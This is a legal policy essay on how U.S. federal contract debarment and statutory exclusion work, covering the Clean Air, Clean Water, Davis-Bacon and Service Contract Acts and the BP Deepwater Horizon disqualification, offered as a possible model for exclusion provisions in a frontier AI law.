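# Statutory exclusion from federal contracts as a model for frontier AI laws

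## How companies are barred from federal contracts

The United States government can refuse to buy goods and services from a company that has broken the law or failed on earlier contracts. Any bar on receiving new federal contracts is called an exclusion. Usually an agency official decides whether to exclude a company, after considering how far the government can still trust it. This is called discretionary debarment, and its rules are in subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for purchasing by executive agencies. Congress can also write a statute that bars companies from federal contracts if they violate it, which is called statutory exclusion. For example, a construction firm that pays its laborers less than the Davis-Bacon Act requires faces a three-year bar on federal contracts.

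Congress has attached exclusion from federal contracts to laws on pollution, wages, drugs in the workplace and false labels of origin. It could do the same in a law on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Whether that would work depends heavily on the wording, because the existing statutes differ much more than the shared term "exclusion" suggests.

### Discretionary debarment, from cause to listing

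Debarment under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is meant to protect the government as a buyer. Under *Subpart 9.4*, agencies may award contracts only to responsible contractors, and officials may debar only "for the Government's protection and not for purposes of punishment." Courts can overturn a debarment that an official meant as punishment, according to the Congressional Research Service's legal survey *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* (2015).

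The test is present responsibility, meaning whether the government can trust the contractor with its business now. Past misconduct is evidence but does not settle the question. A court can take the word "present" very literally, as in *Lion Raisins v. United States* (2001). The Department of Agriculture had suspended a company for falsifying raisin certificates, but it had known of the conduct for well over a year and in that time had awarded the company five contracts, each of which required a finding that the company was responsible. The Court of Federal Claims held the suspension arbitrary. Some courts have declined to extend the decision, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators have strongly criticized it.

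The official needs a cause to bar a company. A conviction or civil judgment is enough, for example for contract fraud, bid-rigging, bribery, tax evasion or false statements. Without a court ruling, the official can act on a preponderance of the evidence (the facts are more likely true than not) that the company seriously breached a contract, owes more than $10,000 in delinquent federal taxes, or knowingly failed to report fraud or a significant overpayment on a contract. The official can also act on any other cause serious enough to affect the company's present responsibility. In principle, this already lets an agency act against a company for grave misconduct in a newly regulated field, even if Congress hasn't named the offense.

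The agency refers the matter to its suspending and debarring official (the "debarring official"). This official may first send an informal letter or go straight to a notice of proposed debarment, which must state the reasons, the cause and the potential effects. Once proposed for debarment, a company is ineligible for new contracts, even before it has had a chance to respond.

The company then has 30 days from receiving the notice to respond in person, in writing or through a representative. A general denial is not enough to dispute the facts, so the company has to identify specific facts that contradict the notice. It must also disclose its affiliates, its other exclusions and any related court cases. If the case does not rest on a conviction or civil judgment, and the response raises a genuine dispute over material facts, the agency must let the company appear with counsel, present witnesses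 and confront the agency's witnesses. These protections grew out of court rulings on due process, which also stop agencies from informally excluding a company by repeatedly denying it contracts based on the same undisclosed allegations.

Much of the argument concerns what the company has done since the misconduct. *Subpart 9.4* contains 17 factors for the official to consider, the last of them open-ended. They include whether the company:

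- had effective internal controls at the time, or adopted them before any government investigation began;
- reported the matter itself, and cooperated afterwards;
- paid what it owed and disciplined the people responsible;
- has a history of similar conduct, or let the wrongdoing become pervasive.

No factor decides the outcome alone. Once a cause for debarment exists, the company must satisfy the official that it is presently responsible and that debarment is unnecessary. *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting* (McAdams, Elling and colleagues, 2026), a primer by government contracts lawyers at Holland & Knight, therefore advises companies to document their corrective measures as carefully as their rebuttals of the allegations.

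The official may decline to debar a company even when a cause for debarment is proven. The official normally has 45 days from the close of the record to decide if the case rests on a conviction or civil judgment, or if nobody disputes the material facts. The case may also end in an administrative agreement, a settlement that lets the company keep or regain its eligibility on conditions. The company generally admits the conduct and accepts measures such as restitution, outside audits or the removal of certain employees from management, and the agency keeps the right to debar if the company breaks the terms. Competitors generally cannot challenge a decision not to debar.

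If the official debars a company, the length of the debarment must match the seriousness of the cause and should generally not exceed three years. But a debarment for drug-free workplace violations can last up to five years, and one for unlawful employment of immigrants lasts one year unless extended. The official can extend a debarment to protect the government, though not solely on the facts behind the original decision, and can shorten it for reasons such as a reversed conviction or a genuine change of ownership.

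The agency must enter the exclusion in the System for Award Management (SAM), the federal database of excluded parties, within three working days of its taking effect. Contracting officers must check SAM after bids or proposals arrive and again immediately before an award. McAdams and colleagues call the effect of a listing "potentially ruinous," which seems fair for a firm that depends on federal work. The exclusion applies to the whole executive branch and, unless the official limits it, to every division of the company. The official can extend it to affiliates by naming them and giving them a chance to respond. Other contractors generally may not give the company a subcontract above $45,000, except for commercial off-the-shelf items.

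Agencies may let an excluded company's existing contracts continue unless the agency head directs otherwise, but they may not add new work, exercise options or place orders above a guaranteed minimum. Agency heads can waive these limits, or the bar on new contracts, if they find a compelling reason to deal with the company. The waiver applies only to that agency.

Suspension temporarily excludes a company when the government cannot wait for a debarment decision. It takes effect immediately and requires only adequate evidence, such as an indictment. It lasts while an investigation or legal proceeding continues, but generally no longer than 12 to 18 months unless legal proceedings have begun.

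A parallel set of rules covers grants, loans and other nonprocurement dealings, and an exclusion under either set applies under both. The two are easy to confuse. McAdams and colleagues point out that the Small Business Administration used the nonprocurement rules, not subpart 9.4, when it suspended nearly 7,000 Minnesota borrowers over suspected fraud at the end of 2025.

### Which text is in force

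The procedure described above is the codified one. In October 2026, the government's acquisition website still showed the edition of *Subpart 9.4* effective March 13, 2026. That edition follows a January 2025 final rule in the Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation*, which brought the procurement and nonprocurement procedures closer together.

But agencies do not necessarily work from that text. An executive order of April 2025 started a rewrite of the whole FAR, and the FAR Council, the interagency body responsible for the regulation, first posted model replacement text instead of amending the regulation. According to the National Law Review, agencies then had 30 days to adopt the model text through class deviations, which are agency-wide departures from the codified rules. Nearly all of them did, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul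 Proposed Rules* (2026). The model text for Part 9 that the Department of Energy (2026) published keeps subpart 9.4 under the same number and title.

Formal rulemaking on Part 9 began only on September 18, 2026, with comments due on October 19 and no announced date for a final rule. Until there is a final rule, a company facing debarment needs to read both the codified text and the relevant agency's deviation, because the details may differ.

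### Statutory exclusion

When Congress writes exclusion into a statute, most of the procedure in subpart 9.4 does not apply. The company is still listed in SAM, but the statute or its regulations set the conditions and length of the exclusion. Lawyers sometimes call this "inducement debarment" because it gives contractors another reason to obey the statute. Protecting the government as a buyer is not the main purpose. For example, Congress bars companies that underpay their workers even if the buildings they deliver are good.

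Some of these statutes permit exclusion, while others make it mandatory, requiring an official to exclude the company after a conviction or finding. Automatic exclusion is the strictest form of mandatory exclusion because it takes effect by law upon the conviction or finding, without an official's decision.

The Congressional Research Service tried to list every procurement-related exclusion in the United States Code as of May 2015 and found 17 statutes. Twelve make exclusion mandatory, and five leave it to discretion. Besides the environmental and wage laws, the 17 include the Buy American Act, on the use of domestic materials in public works, and a provision against misrepresenting a firm's size or status to win small-business preferences. Another bars universities from defense contracts if they keep military recruiters off campus. Five statutes punish false "Made in America" labels, and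 three of these make exclusion mandatory while two make it discretionary, for nearly the same conduct. This inconsistency is hard to explain as deliberate policy, and the list as a whole looks more like the product of separate bargains than a system.

The word "shall" alone also does not show that exclusion is automatic, because the table names a responsible official for each of the 12 mandatory statutes. The Congressional Research Service adds that, because these exclusions are punitive, an agency could argue that imposing one falls within its prosecutorial discretion, much like a decision to bring charges.

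The figure of 17 describes the law in 2015, and Congress may have amended or repealed any of the entries since then. The table also lacks some bars in force today. The codified *Subpart 9.4* forbids agencies to contract with companies declared ineligible under an arms control statute (22 U.S.C. 2593e), and it makes a false certification about arms control violations a cause for debarment of at least two years. It also refers to orders under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which have their own rules elsewhere in the FAR. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 restricts certain telecommunications equipment and services, and Mondaq's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking To Implement FAR Overhaul* reports that the FAR Council proposed revisions in June 2026 to the rules under that section.

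Several of these newer measures serve a different purpose, which is to keep risky suppliers out of government systems. According to FedScoop's *Over 1,000 pages on FAR overhaul heads to formal rulemaking process* (2026), the council has proposed a single "do not buy" list for entities that pose security risks, including certain Chinese telecommunications companies and the Russian firm Kaspersky Lab. Such a ban gives the supplier little reason to change its behavior, so it is a weaker precedent for a law meant to change how AI developers act.

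### Six questions to put to each statute

Six questions bring out how an exclusion statute works. The answers below come from the 17 statutes in the 2015 survey.

| Question | Answers in the Congressional Research Service survey |
|---|---|
| What triggers exclusion? | A conviction in 5 statutes. In the other 12, a violation, a false statement or a finding can be enough. |
| Who decides? | Usually the head of the agency that administers the statute; in a few cases the head of the contracting agency. |
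| What is barred? | Contracts across the government in 10 statutes, though 2 of these reach only the facility where the crime occurred. Contracts with one department or under one program in 6. For 1 the survey gives no scope. |
| For how long? | Three years in 5 statutes, until the problem is corrected in 4, no stated period in 5, and some other minimum or maximum in 3. |
| How does it end? | A fixed term runs out, or the violation stops; under the two environmental statutes an official must certify the correction. |
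| Who can waive it? | The President under 2 statutes and the Secretary of Labor under 2. The other 13 contain no waiver. |

The trigger for exclusion probably matters most. If the trigger is a conviction, a court has already found the facts under the strictest standard of proof, so an agency has little left to establish. But convictions of large companies take years and often never come, so a statute that requires one may rarely exclude anybody. An agency finding can come much sooner, but it leads to a dispute over whether the agency gave the company a fair hearing. How an exclusion ends also matters. A three-year term expires on schedule whether or not the company reforms, whereas a bar that lasts until the company corrects the problem rewards quick correction. Such a bar could continue indefinitely if the company cannot or will not correct the problem.

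## The Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act bar the facility where the crime occurred

A company convicted of certain crimes under the Clean Air Act or the Clean Water Act automatically and immediately becomes ineligible for federal contracts at the site of the crime. It stays ineligible until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that it has corrected the problem.

Congress created the first of these bars in 1970, in section 306 of the Clean Air Act. The current text, in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, prohibits federal agencies from contracting with a convicted person for work at the facility where the violation occurred if that person owns, leases or supervises the facility. Congress enacted nearly the same wording in 1972 in section 508 of the Clean Water Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Federal procurement*.

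Both acts also required the President to issue an order putting the policy into effect. President Nixon's Executive Order 11738 of September 1973 covers both acts and replaced a 1971 order on air pollution alone. It required the EPA to publish lists of facilities where violations had led to convictions, with the names and addresses of the convicted persons, and to send the lists to every agency. It extended the bar on contracts to grants and loans, and required contracts to include a clause on complying with the two acts. In 1994 Congress prohibited such clauses, and any certification by the contractor, in purchases of commercial items, so an agency buying these items has to rely on the list.

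The EPA's enforcement office used to administer these exclusions. In the early 1990s the agency moved that work to the part of its administration that already handled discretionary debarment, according to an EPA history of the program.

### From conviction to listing

The crimes that trigger the bar are in 42 U.S.C. 7413(c) and 33 U.S.C. 1319(c). Under the Clean Air Act, they include knowing violations of emission rules and permits, false statements, tampering with monitoring equipment, and releases of hazardous pollutants that put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the Clean Water Act, they include knowing and negligent violations of discharge rules, knowing endangerment of people, and false statements. A negligent violation triggers the bar even though it is only a misdemeanor, but a civil penalty of any size does not.

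In 1990 Congress extended the Clean Air Act bar from crimes in the first paragraph of section 7413(c) to crimes in the whole subsection. It also required companies convicted under the paragraph on false statements and tampering to correct any pollution violation associated with the crime. For example, a refinery that falsified its records to hide a leak must fix both the records and the leak.

The EPA's rules for both bars (2 CFR part 1532, subpart J) call these exclusions "disqualification" to separate them from discretionary suspension and debarment. The conviction itself disqualifies the company, and the EPA enters the company and the facility in SAM as soon as possible after it learns of the conviction. It ordinarily does this before notifying the company or giving it a chance to discuss the matter. The agency tries to send notice afterwards, but only "as a courtesy."

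This contrasts with the notice and 30-day response period under subpart 9.4. The EPA's justification is that the statutes mandate the exclusion and put everyone on legal notice that a conviction disqualifies. A hearing before the listing would also have little to settle, because a criminal court has already established guilt and nobody has discretion over the consequence. But the listing also depends on which facility the violation occurred at, and the court may not have determined that.

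News of an automatic exclusion can also take time to reach the people who award contracts. The EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014) with BP, which settled the case described below, shows that the EPA sent its notice of disqualification 89 days after the first of three BP convictions, 8 days after the second and 3 days after the third. The bar legally applied throughout those 89 days, but a contracting officer may have had no way of knowing about it.

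The number of companies these provisions exclude is hard to establish. The EPA's *Suspension and Debarment Program* page, updated in December 2025, describes the disqualifications but gives no count. Governmentwide reports on exclusion often come late. According to Jenner & Block's *Suspension and Debarment FY 2025 by the Numbers*, the latest one covers fiscal year 2023 and was issued on December 31, 2024. These reports also count actions instead of companies, so one company can appear several times.

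### Who and what the bar covers

The Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act bars apply only when a convicted person would perform a federal contract at the violating facility and owns, leases or supervises it. Section 1532.1110 of the EPA's regulation has the same conditions. The Congressional Research Service likewise describes both bars as governmentwide but limited to the facility that gave rise to the conviction. Section 1532.1130 seems to go further because it applies the disqualification to both the convicted person and the violating facility, and the listing names both. The statutory conditions resolve most of this difference, so a convicted company can still win federal contracts that it performs entirely elsewhere.

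Suppose a chemical company has two plants and a court convicts it of polluting a river from one of them. It can't supply the Navy from that plant, but it can from the other. If it sells the polluting plant to an unrelated buyer, the statutory bar no longer applies, because the convicted company no longer owns, leases or supervises the plant. Executive Order 11738 is broader. It forbids contracts performed even partly at a listed facility, whoever the contractor is, so the buyer would want the EPA to take the plant off the list before the sale.

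The definitions are wide in other respects:

- A violating facility can be a building, plant, mine, vessel or "site of operations," and a site with several buildings counts as a single facility unless the EPA limits it.
- A person can be an individual, a corporation, a state or a city, so a city convicted over its own sewage plant could lose federal grants for that plant.
- The bar applies if the company would do any part of the work at the facility, and it covers subcontracts, grants and loans as well as contracts.

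Facilities outside the United States are exempt from the executive order.

The Clean Air Act lets the EPA extend the bar to other facilities that the convicted person owns or operates. Congress added that power in 1990 and set no test for using it. The Clean Water Act has no such provision, which is consistent with its legislative history. A 1972 Senate report described the bar as limited to the facility "rather than an entire corporate entity or operating division," and supported letting a company's unrelated second plant bid for contracts. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2013), a court filing by several business associations in support of BP, quotes that passage.

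After a Clean Water Act conviction, the EPA must use discretionary suspension or debarment to exclude a company's other facilities. The regulation provides for this when the automatic bar is too narrow to address the risk to the government, or when a company appears to be evading it.

### Exemptions

Under both acts, the President may exempt a contract, loan or grant if the "paramount interest of the United States" requires it, and must notify Congress. But Executive Order 11738 also lets the head of an agency exempt that agency's own contracts, and the EPA's regulation lets a designee do so.

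The agency head must first consult the EPA's debarring official, explain the paramount interest in writing and send the EPA a copy. Under the executive order, an exemption lasts at most a year, though the agency head can renew it after making a new determination. The order also requires the EPA to report all exemptions to the President and Congress annually. The agency that wants the contract decides whether there is a "paramount interest", just as it decides whether there is a "compelling reason" to deal with a company under discretionary debarment, though "paramount interest" sounds like the stricter standard.

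### Correcting the condition

Neither bar has a fixed term. Each ends when the EPA certifies that the company has corrected "the condition giving rise to" the conviction. The EPA interprets this condition to cover much more than the physical problem, such as a broken valve or a missing filter. Under its regulation, the debarring official must find that the company has dealt with all the "technical and non-technical causes, conditions and consequences" of its actions. The official must be satisfied that the government can do business with the company confidently and that the company's future operations will comply with both acts.

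According to the EPA's *Reinstatement Considerations Guidance*, the staff who advise the official on each request also distinguish between technical and non-technical causes. A technical cause might be a treatment system too small for the plant, while a non-technical cause might be a manager who ignored warnings or a bonus scheme that rewarded skipping maintenance. For companies, the regulation requires the official to consider the "attitude, policies, practices and procedures" that contributed to the crime, and any changes since.

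A company could reasonably object that Congress required only that the condition be corrected, and that the EPA has replaced this with a general judgment of character. The EPA's better argument is that if management ignored warnings about a valve, replacing the valve does not correct the condition that caused the crime. Either way, the official regains much of the discretion that Congress removed. Although exclusion is automatic, the official decides when to readmit the company, using a test that resembles present responsibility.

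The company has to ask for reinstatement in writing, explain what led to the conviction and document how it has corrected those conditions. It can first talk informally with EPA staff, but its request is not officially before the debarring official while those talks continue. The official may ask the Justice Department, EPA regional offices or state and local governments for comments, and must give the company a chance to answer important allegations. If the two sides genuinely disagree about a material fact, the EPA holds a fact-finding proceeding. The official usually decides within 45 days of the record closing.

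A company that loses can ask the official to reconsider errors of fact or law. It also has 30 days to ask the director of the EPA's Office of Grants and Debarment for a review. The director may refuse to review the case, and can reverse the decision only for a clear error or an arbitrary or abusive use of discretion. This appeal is fairly weak for a company whose exclusion has no end date.

Alternatively, the EPA can make an administrative agreement at any time, even as part of a criminal plea deal. A company can therefore negotiate its return before the conviction that excludes it. The agreement must include a certification that the company has corrected the condition. If the company obtained that certification with false or incomplete information, or breaks a material term of the agreement, the EPA may suspend or debar those responsible.

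### BP and the Houston headquarters

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out while the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was working on it. Explosions killed 11 people, and the well released oil into the Gulf. On November 15, 2012, the subsidiary BP Exploration and Production agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal counts, 11 of them for the deaths. Only one count, a misdemeanor, was under the Clean Water Act.

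On November 28, 2012, before the conviction, the EPA, acting as lead agency for the government, suspended the subsidiary, its parent company BP p.l.c. and a number of affiliates from new federal contracts. Existing contracts continued. The EPA's *BP Temporarily Suspended from New Contracts with the Federal Government* (2012) attributes the decision to BP's "lack of business integrity" in the disaster and its response. This was an ordinary discretionary suspension based on the criminal charges. By March 2014 it covered 25 BP companies, according to an EPA release in the National Law Review.

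The federal court in New Orleans accepted the plea on January 29, 2013, which triggered the automatic bar. Three days later the EPA sent BP Exploration and Production a notice of statutory disqualification that listed the company's Houston headquarters as the violating facility.

| | Discretionary suspension | Statutory disqualification |
|---|---|---|
| Start | November 28, 2012 | January 29, 2013, with notice on February 1 |
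| Basis | Criminal charges and doubts about BP's integrity | Conviction for a Clean Water Act misdemeanor |
| Companies | 25 BP companies, including the parent | BP Exploration and Production |
| Work barred | New federal contracts and grants anywhere | New federal contracts and grants performed at the Houston headquarters |
| Condition for ending it | Evidence that BP met federal business standards | EPA certification that BP had corrected the condition |
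| End | March 13, 2014 | March 13, 2014 |

The discretionary suspension thus came two months earlier than the disqualification and covered far more of BP's business. The disqualification added an indefinite bar on the head office.

An office in Houston, several hundred miles from the well, is an unexpected facility to bar for an oil spill. The most likely legal basis is the regulation's definition of a violating facility, which covers a location "at which or from which" a company may perform a federal contract. An oil company arguably runs its federal leases from its headquarters. But the location must also have given rise to the conviction, so the EPA would have to argue that at least some of the criminal conduct, such as poor supervision of the drilling, took place in Houston. The EPA's emphasis on non-technical causes supports that argument, since those causes are often found in management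 offices.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies disagreed, arguing that the Clean Water Act bars work only at the facility where the violation "occurred." They said the EPA was in effect giving itself the power to extend the bar to other facilities, which Congress had granted only in the Clean Air Act. They also cited the EPA's own listing guidance, under which a conviction leads to no listing if the violating facility no longer exists, and the rig no longer existed. If the EPA thought BP as a whole was a risk, they argued, it should have used discretionary suspension or debarment, which have procedures that protect contractors.

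The business groups' reading seems to fit the statute's wording better. Oddly, though, the automatic bar would then cover nothing if an accident destroyed the site where it happened. The government can still use discretionary exclusion, as it did with BP, but the automatic bar would have no effect in the worst cases. A law that applied exclusion to some other unit smaller than the company, such as an AI model or system, could have the same problem if the developer had already withdrawn it.

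BP objected to the suspensions and the disqualification in February 2013. The EPA continued the suspensions in July, and on August 12 BP and its affiliates sued in federal court in Texas to overturn both exclusions. In November the EPA proposed to debar the companies as well. The agreement of March 13, 2014, ended the dispute before the court decided whether a headquarters can be a violating facility. It required BP to have its lawsuit dismissed within seven days and barred it from bringing the same claims again.

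In return, the EPA lifted the suspensions and the disqualification, and BP could immediately compete for new federal contracts. For five years, BP had to maintain specified ethics, corporate governance and safety programs, submit annual reports and accept review by an independent auditor. The EPA could exclude it again for a material breach. The agreement also states that it is "not an endorsement" of BP's ethics or safety programs, and that the official was resolving the case based on BP's obligation to comply. The bar is meant to last until the company has corrected the condition, but the EPA appears to have accepted enforceable promises in place of at least part of the correction.

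The agreement also lifted two older disqualifications. One BP subsidiary had been ineligible at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, since a Clean Water Act conviction in November 2007 over two oil spills. Another had been ineligible at its Texas City refinery since a Clean Air Act conviction in March 2009 over an explosion there. Both subsidiaries had completed their probation by March 2012, but the disqualifications continued for two more years. The Texas City disqualification remained in place even after BP sold the refinery in February 2013.

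These cases weaken the idea that barring a company until it corrects a problem makes it do so quickly. The EPA acknowledged in its July 2013 decision, which the Chamber's brief quotes, that BP could still do business with the government after such convictions. If BP did little federal work at Prudhoe Bay or Texas City, the bars there had little effect on its business, and it had no urgent reason to seek reinstatement. It reached an agreement on all three disqualifications only after the EPA had suspended companies across the BP group.

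## The Davis-Bacon Act and Service Contract Act bar employers who underpay

An employer that underpays its workers on a federal contract can lose the right to new federal contracts for three years, even without a criminal conviction. The Davis-Bacon Act applies this rule to construction, and the Service Contract Act applies it to services such as cleaning, guarding and hauling mail. The Walsh-Healey Act follows the same three-year model for supply contracts. The Labor Department investigates, and its own judges and review board decide whether the employer broke the law.

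The two acts treat honest mistakes differently. Davis-Bacon bars only employers that "disregarded their obligations," so the department has to show fault. The Service Contract Act bars any employer that violated it, unless the employer can show "unusual circumstances." The Service Contract Act's wording is much harsher, but in recent years the department has debarred similarly few employers under each act.

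### What employers must pay

The Davis-Bacon Act generally covers federally funded construction projects worth more than $2,000. Contractors and subcontractors must pay laborers and mechanics at least the wages and fringe benefits that prevail locally for the same kind of work. Through laws known as the "related acts," Congress has also applied these wage rules to many programs that help pay for construction with grants, loans or guarantees.

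The Service Contract Act of 1965 covers contracts above $2,500 whose main purpose is to provide services in the United States. It aims to stop companies from winning government work by paying the lowest wages. The best account of how the Labor Department enforces it is *Federal Contracting* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The department's Wage and Hour Division sets minimum rates each year for more than 300 occupations in 205 metropolitan areas. On some contracts, the employer must instead match a collective bargaining agreement that applied under the previous contract.

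Employers can break these rules without meaning to. Fringe benefits are complicated to calculate, and they were the most common problem GAO found, appearing in 82 percent of cases with violations. Employers also put workers in the wrong job category. One contractor for the Department of Veterans Affairs classified its computer help desk staff as data entry operators, which led to $140,000 in wage violations. Other violations are harder to explain as mistakes. For example, a Postal Service cleaning contractor gave its workers no vacation pay for two years.

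### From an investigation to a three-year listing

Workers cannot sue under the Service Contract Act, so enforcement depends on the Wage and Hour Division. In July 2020, the division had about 760 investigators, who also enforced the federal minimum wage, overtime and child labor laws. Service Contract Act cases were about 3 percent of their work. Most of these cases began with a complaint, and the division started the rest itself.

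The investigators need the contract and other documents from the agency that awarded it, and some agencies take months to reply. If the investigators find underpayments, the division calculates the back wages. If the employer can't or won't pay, the contracting agency may withhold the money from the employer's contract payments. Under *29 C.F.R. Subpart E*, the agency can also take it from the employer's other federal contracts. But withholding often fails. From fiscal year 2014 through 2019, the division made 204 withholding requests for about $23 million, and agencies withheld only $4 million.

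The division and the department's regional lawyers review each case and decide separately whether to seek debarment. If they do, the case goes to an administrative law judge, who works for the department but holds a formal hearing. The losing side can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board, and an employer that loses there can generally go to federal court. An employer can also skip the hearing by accepting debarment voluntarily, or it can sign a compliance agreement, which resembles the administrative agreements in discretionary debarment. Under a compliance agreement, the employer may accept monitoring, pay the back wages in installments or stop bidding for a time. Some agreements provide for voluntary debarment if the employer misses a payment.

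A contested case can take years. In *A to Z Maintenance Corp. v. Dole*, the Department of Labor filed its complaint in August 1985, the hearing took place in 1987, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in 1989.

The employer can keep winning federal contracts during this time, because the Service Contract Act has no equivalent of suspension. Under subpart 9.4, by contrast, a company becomes ineligible as soon as an agency proposes to debar it. A Labor Department official told GAO about a contractor that won new contracts and kept violating the act during its lengthy debarment case. A mandatory exclusion can therefore take longer to protect the government than a discretionary one.

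The contracting agency could close this gap by suspending the employer under subpart 9.4. But agencies seldom use discretionary exclusion for labor violations, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Congressionally Mandated Study on Contractor Debarments for Violations of U.S. Labor Laws* (2022). Congress had asked the center, a research group that the Defense Department set up, to examine proposals to bar labor-law violators more generally. The center's interviews showed that contracting agencies rarely have the expertise or background information to start such a case. The Labor Department's ordinary debarment policy, *Debarment, Suspension, and Ineligibility*, excludes cases under both wage acts.

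Once the department has debarred an employer, its name goes on a list of ineligible firms, and contracting officers look for it in SAM. Some have had trouble finding it. GAO found that the department did not always enter the identification number that distinguishes one company from another, so officers had to search by name. Two other weaknesses are harder to fix with better data:

- A long contract that the employer already holds can outlast the three years.
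- Some owners start a new business under another name, or a relative's name, and bid again.

Congress anticipated the second problem. The Davis-Bacon bar also covers any firm in which a listed person has an interest, and the Service Contract Act bar covers any firm in which the interest is substantial. The Department of Labor can list individuals as well as companies. Under the Service Contract Act, these individuals include managers and anyone with "de facto control" of daily operations, according to the department's *SCA Benchbook* (2021), a digest of decisions for its judges. Retiring does not end the case. But if an owner puts a firm in a relative's name, a contracting officer will find no formal interest.

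### "Disregard" under the Davis-Bacon Act

The Davis-Bacon Act (40 U.S.C. 3144) bars persons who "have disregarded their obligations to employees and subcontractors," but does not define disregard. Under Labor Department decisions, the employer must have known that it was underpaying, or been so careless about its duties that the carelessness amounts to knowledge. Underpayment through ordinary negligence is not enough.

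Suppose a roofing contractor reads the wrong line of a wage schedule, pays everyone a dollar an hour too little and makes up the difference when an investigator points it out. The contractor owes back wages, but it has probably not disregarded its obligations. A contractor that knows the correct rate, pays less and reports the correct rate on its payroll records has almost certainly disregarded them. Cases in between are harder, such as when a contractor never checks the schedule.

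In December 2025 the Department of Labor announced that it had debarred J. Solano HVAC, a Maryland subcontractor on two affordable housing projects in Washington, and its owner for three years. The department's *US Labor Department recovers $596K for 31 workers denied full wages* describes a kickback scheme and the recovery of $596,443, or about $19,000 per worker. The law firm PilieroMazza describes the violations as willful and reports that the company also classified skilled sheet metal workers and pipefitters as lower-skilled laborers. The misclassification alone might have been a mistake, but the kickbacks are unlikely to have been accidental.

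The Davis-Bacon Act directs the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, to distribute a list of persons "whom the Comptroller General has found" to have disregarded their obligations. In practice, the Labor Department makes the finding. The Congressional Research Service points out that the department's regulation has it send the names to the Comptroller General for listing. The Service Contract Act also has the Secretary of Labor forward names to the Comptroller General, but it expressly allows the Secretary or another federal agency to make the finding.

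The split has caused at least some legal uncertainty. In a 2001 Davis-Bacon case, a building contractor asked the Administrative Review Board to reconsider its debarment. According to the Department of Labor digest, the board was unsure it had the power to do so, partly because its authority might conflict with the Comptroller General's. It avoided the question by ruling that the contractor had waited too long to ask. A new statute could easily avoid this problem by having the same official find violations and list the violators.

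The terms of exclusion under the related acts come from the department's regulation, 29 CFR 5.12, so the department could change them without Congress, and it did in 2023. Until then, exclusion required an "aggravated or willful" violation and could last less than three years. A debarred firm could ask to come off the list after six months. Under the old provision, which the Acquisition Innovation Research Center reproduces, the firm first had to repay its workers in full. It then had to show "a current responsibility to comply" with the wage laws, and the department had to confirm through an investigation that the firm was complying.

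The 2023 rule replaced this with the Davis-Bacon standard of disregard and a fixed three-year term, and it abolished early removal. The fixed term was still in force in June 2026, according to *Debarment proceedings*, a copy of the regulation from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. The change simplified the system, since one project often falls under both Davis-Bacon and a related act. But ending early removal took away a reward for reforming quickly.

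### "Unusual circumstances" under the Service Contract Act

The Service Contract Act, by contrast, makes a ban the default. Under the U.S. Code's *Three-year prohibition on new contracts in case of violation* (41 U.S.C. 6706), a firm on the list of violators may not receive a federal contract for three years unless the Secretary of Labor "recommends otherwise because of unusual circumstances." Without that recommendation, the department must forward the firm's name within 90 days after a hearing examiner finds a violation. Congress did not require the violation to be serious or deliberate, and it did not define "unusual circumstances."

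The department has defined them in 29 CFR 4.188. The employer has the burden of proof, and the Acquisition Innovation Research Center sets out the test in three parts, following a 2008 decision of the review board:

1. The employer must show that the violation was not willful, deliberate or aggravated, and did not result from culpable conduct.
2. It must show a good compliance history, cooperation with the investigation, repayment of the money due and sufficient assurances that it will comply in future.
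3. If it succeeds on both, the department weighs other factors. These include earlier investigations, poor records that impeded the investigation, the seriousness of the violations, the employer's efforts to comply and whether its liability turned on a genuinely doubtful legal question.

An employer that fails the first part cannot avoid debarment, whatever it has done since. A former officer of a company called Rasputin argued that his debarment was unlawful because it rested partly on a wage debt that he had discharged in bankruptcy. A federal court in Ohio rejected the argument in 2005, and an appeals court affirmed the next year. The Department of Labor digest quotes the court's reasoning that the review board would have debarred him even if he had repaid the debt, because it had found his conduct culpable.

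"Culpable" is a broad term here. It includes neglect, and the digest lists ignorance of the law, poor business judgment, missing payroll records and ignoring the government's advice among the conduct that has led to debarment. Employers have escaped for reasons that can sound similar. The digest's examples include:

- trivial violations;
- immediate correction;
- a reasonable mistake in judgment that did not harm employees;
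- unexpected expenses;
- an employer that had corrected its deficiencies and would have gone out of business if debarred.

A clear rule is hard to draw from these lists. Unexpected expenses excused one employer, but another lost because the contract and the law required the costs it had not expected. A mistake in judgment may count as reasonable or as poor business judgment. An employer that made an honest mistake therefore can't be confident that a judge will agree, so it has a strong reason to settle.

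The department may bring a case even against an employer that promptly corrects its underpayments. Elaine's, a cleaning company, twice failed to pay fringe benefits and once withheld holiday pay from workers who had missed the day before or after the holiday. The court opinion on FindLaw states that the company corrected these errors promptly once it learned of them. The department still brought a case, and the administrative law judge found culpable conduct and refused the exception. The company then went to federal court.

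International Services, a contractor facing a much larger claim, settled the first time. The Department of Labor accused the company and some of its executives of repeated violations and underpayments of at least $134,756, according to *Karawia et al v. United States Department of Labor* (2009), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The company had repaid the full amount by the time the department filed its complaint in March 1999, but the department still sought a three-year debarment. The two sides settled with a consent order in May 2001.

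The department debarred the company after the settlement, and the court upheld the debarment in May 2009. In *Debarment for Service Contract Act Violations*, a law firm's note on the ruling, Whytsell (2009) cited the ruling as evidence that contractors "face tough odds" on appeal and wrote that debarment is "theoretically the norm, not the exception."

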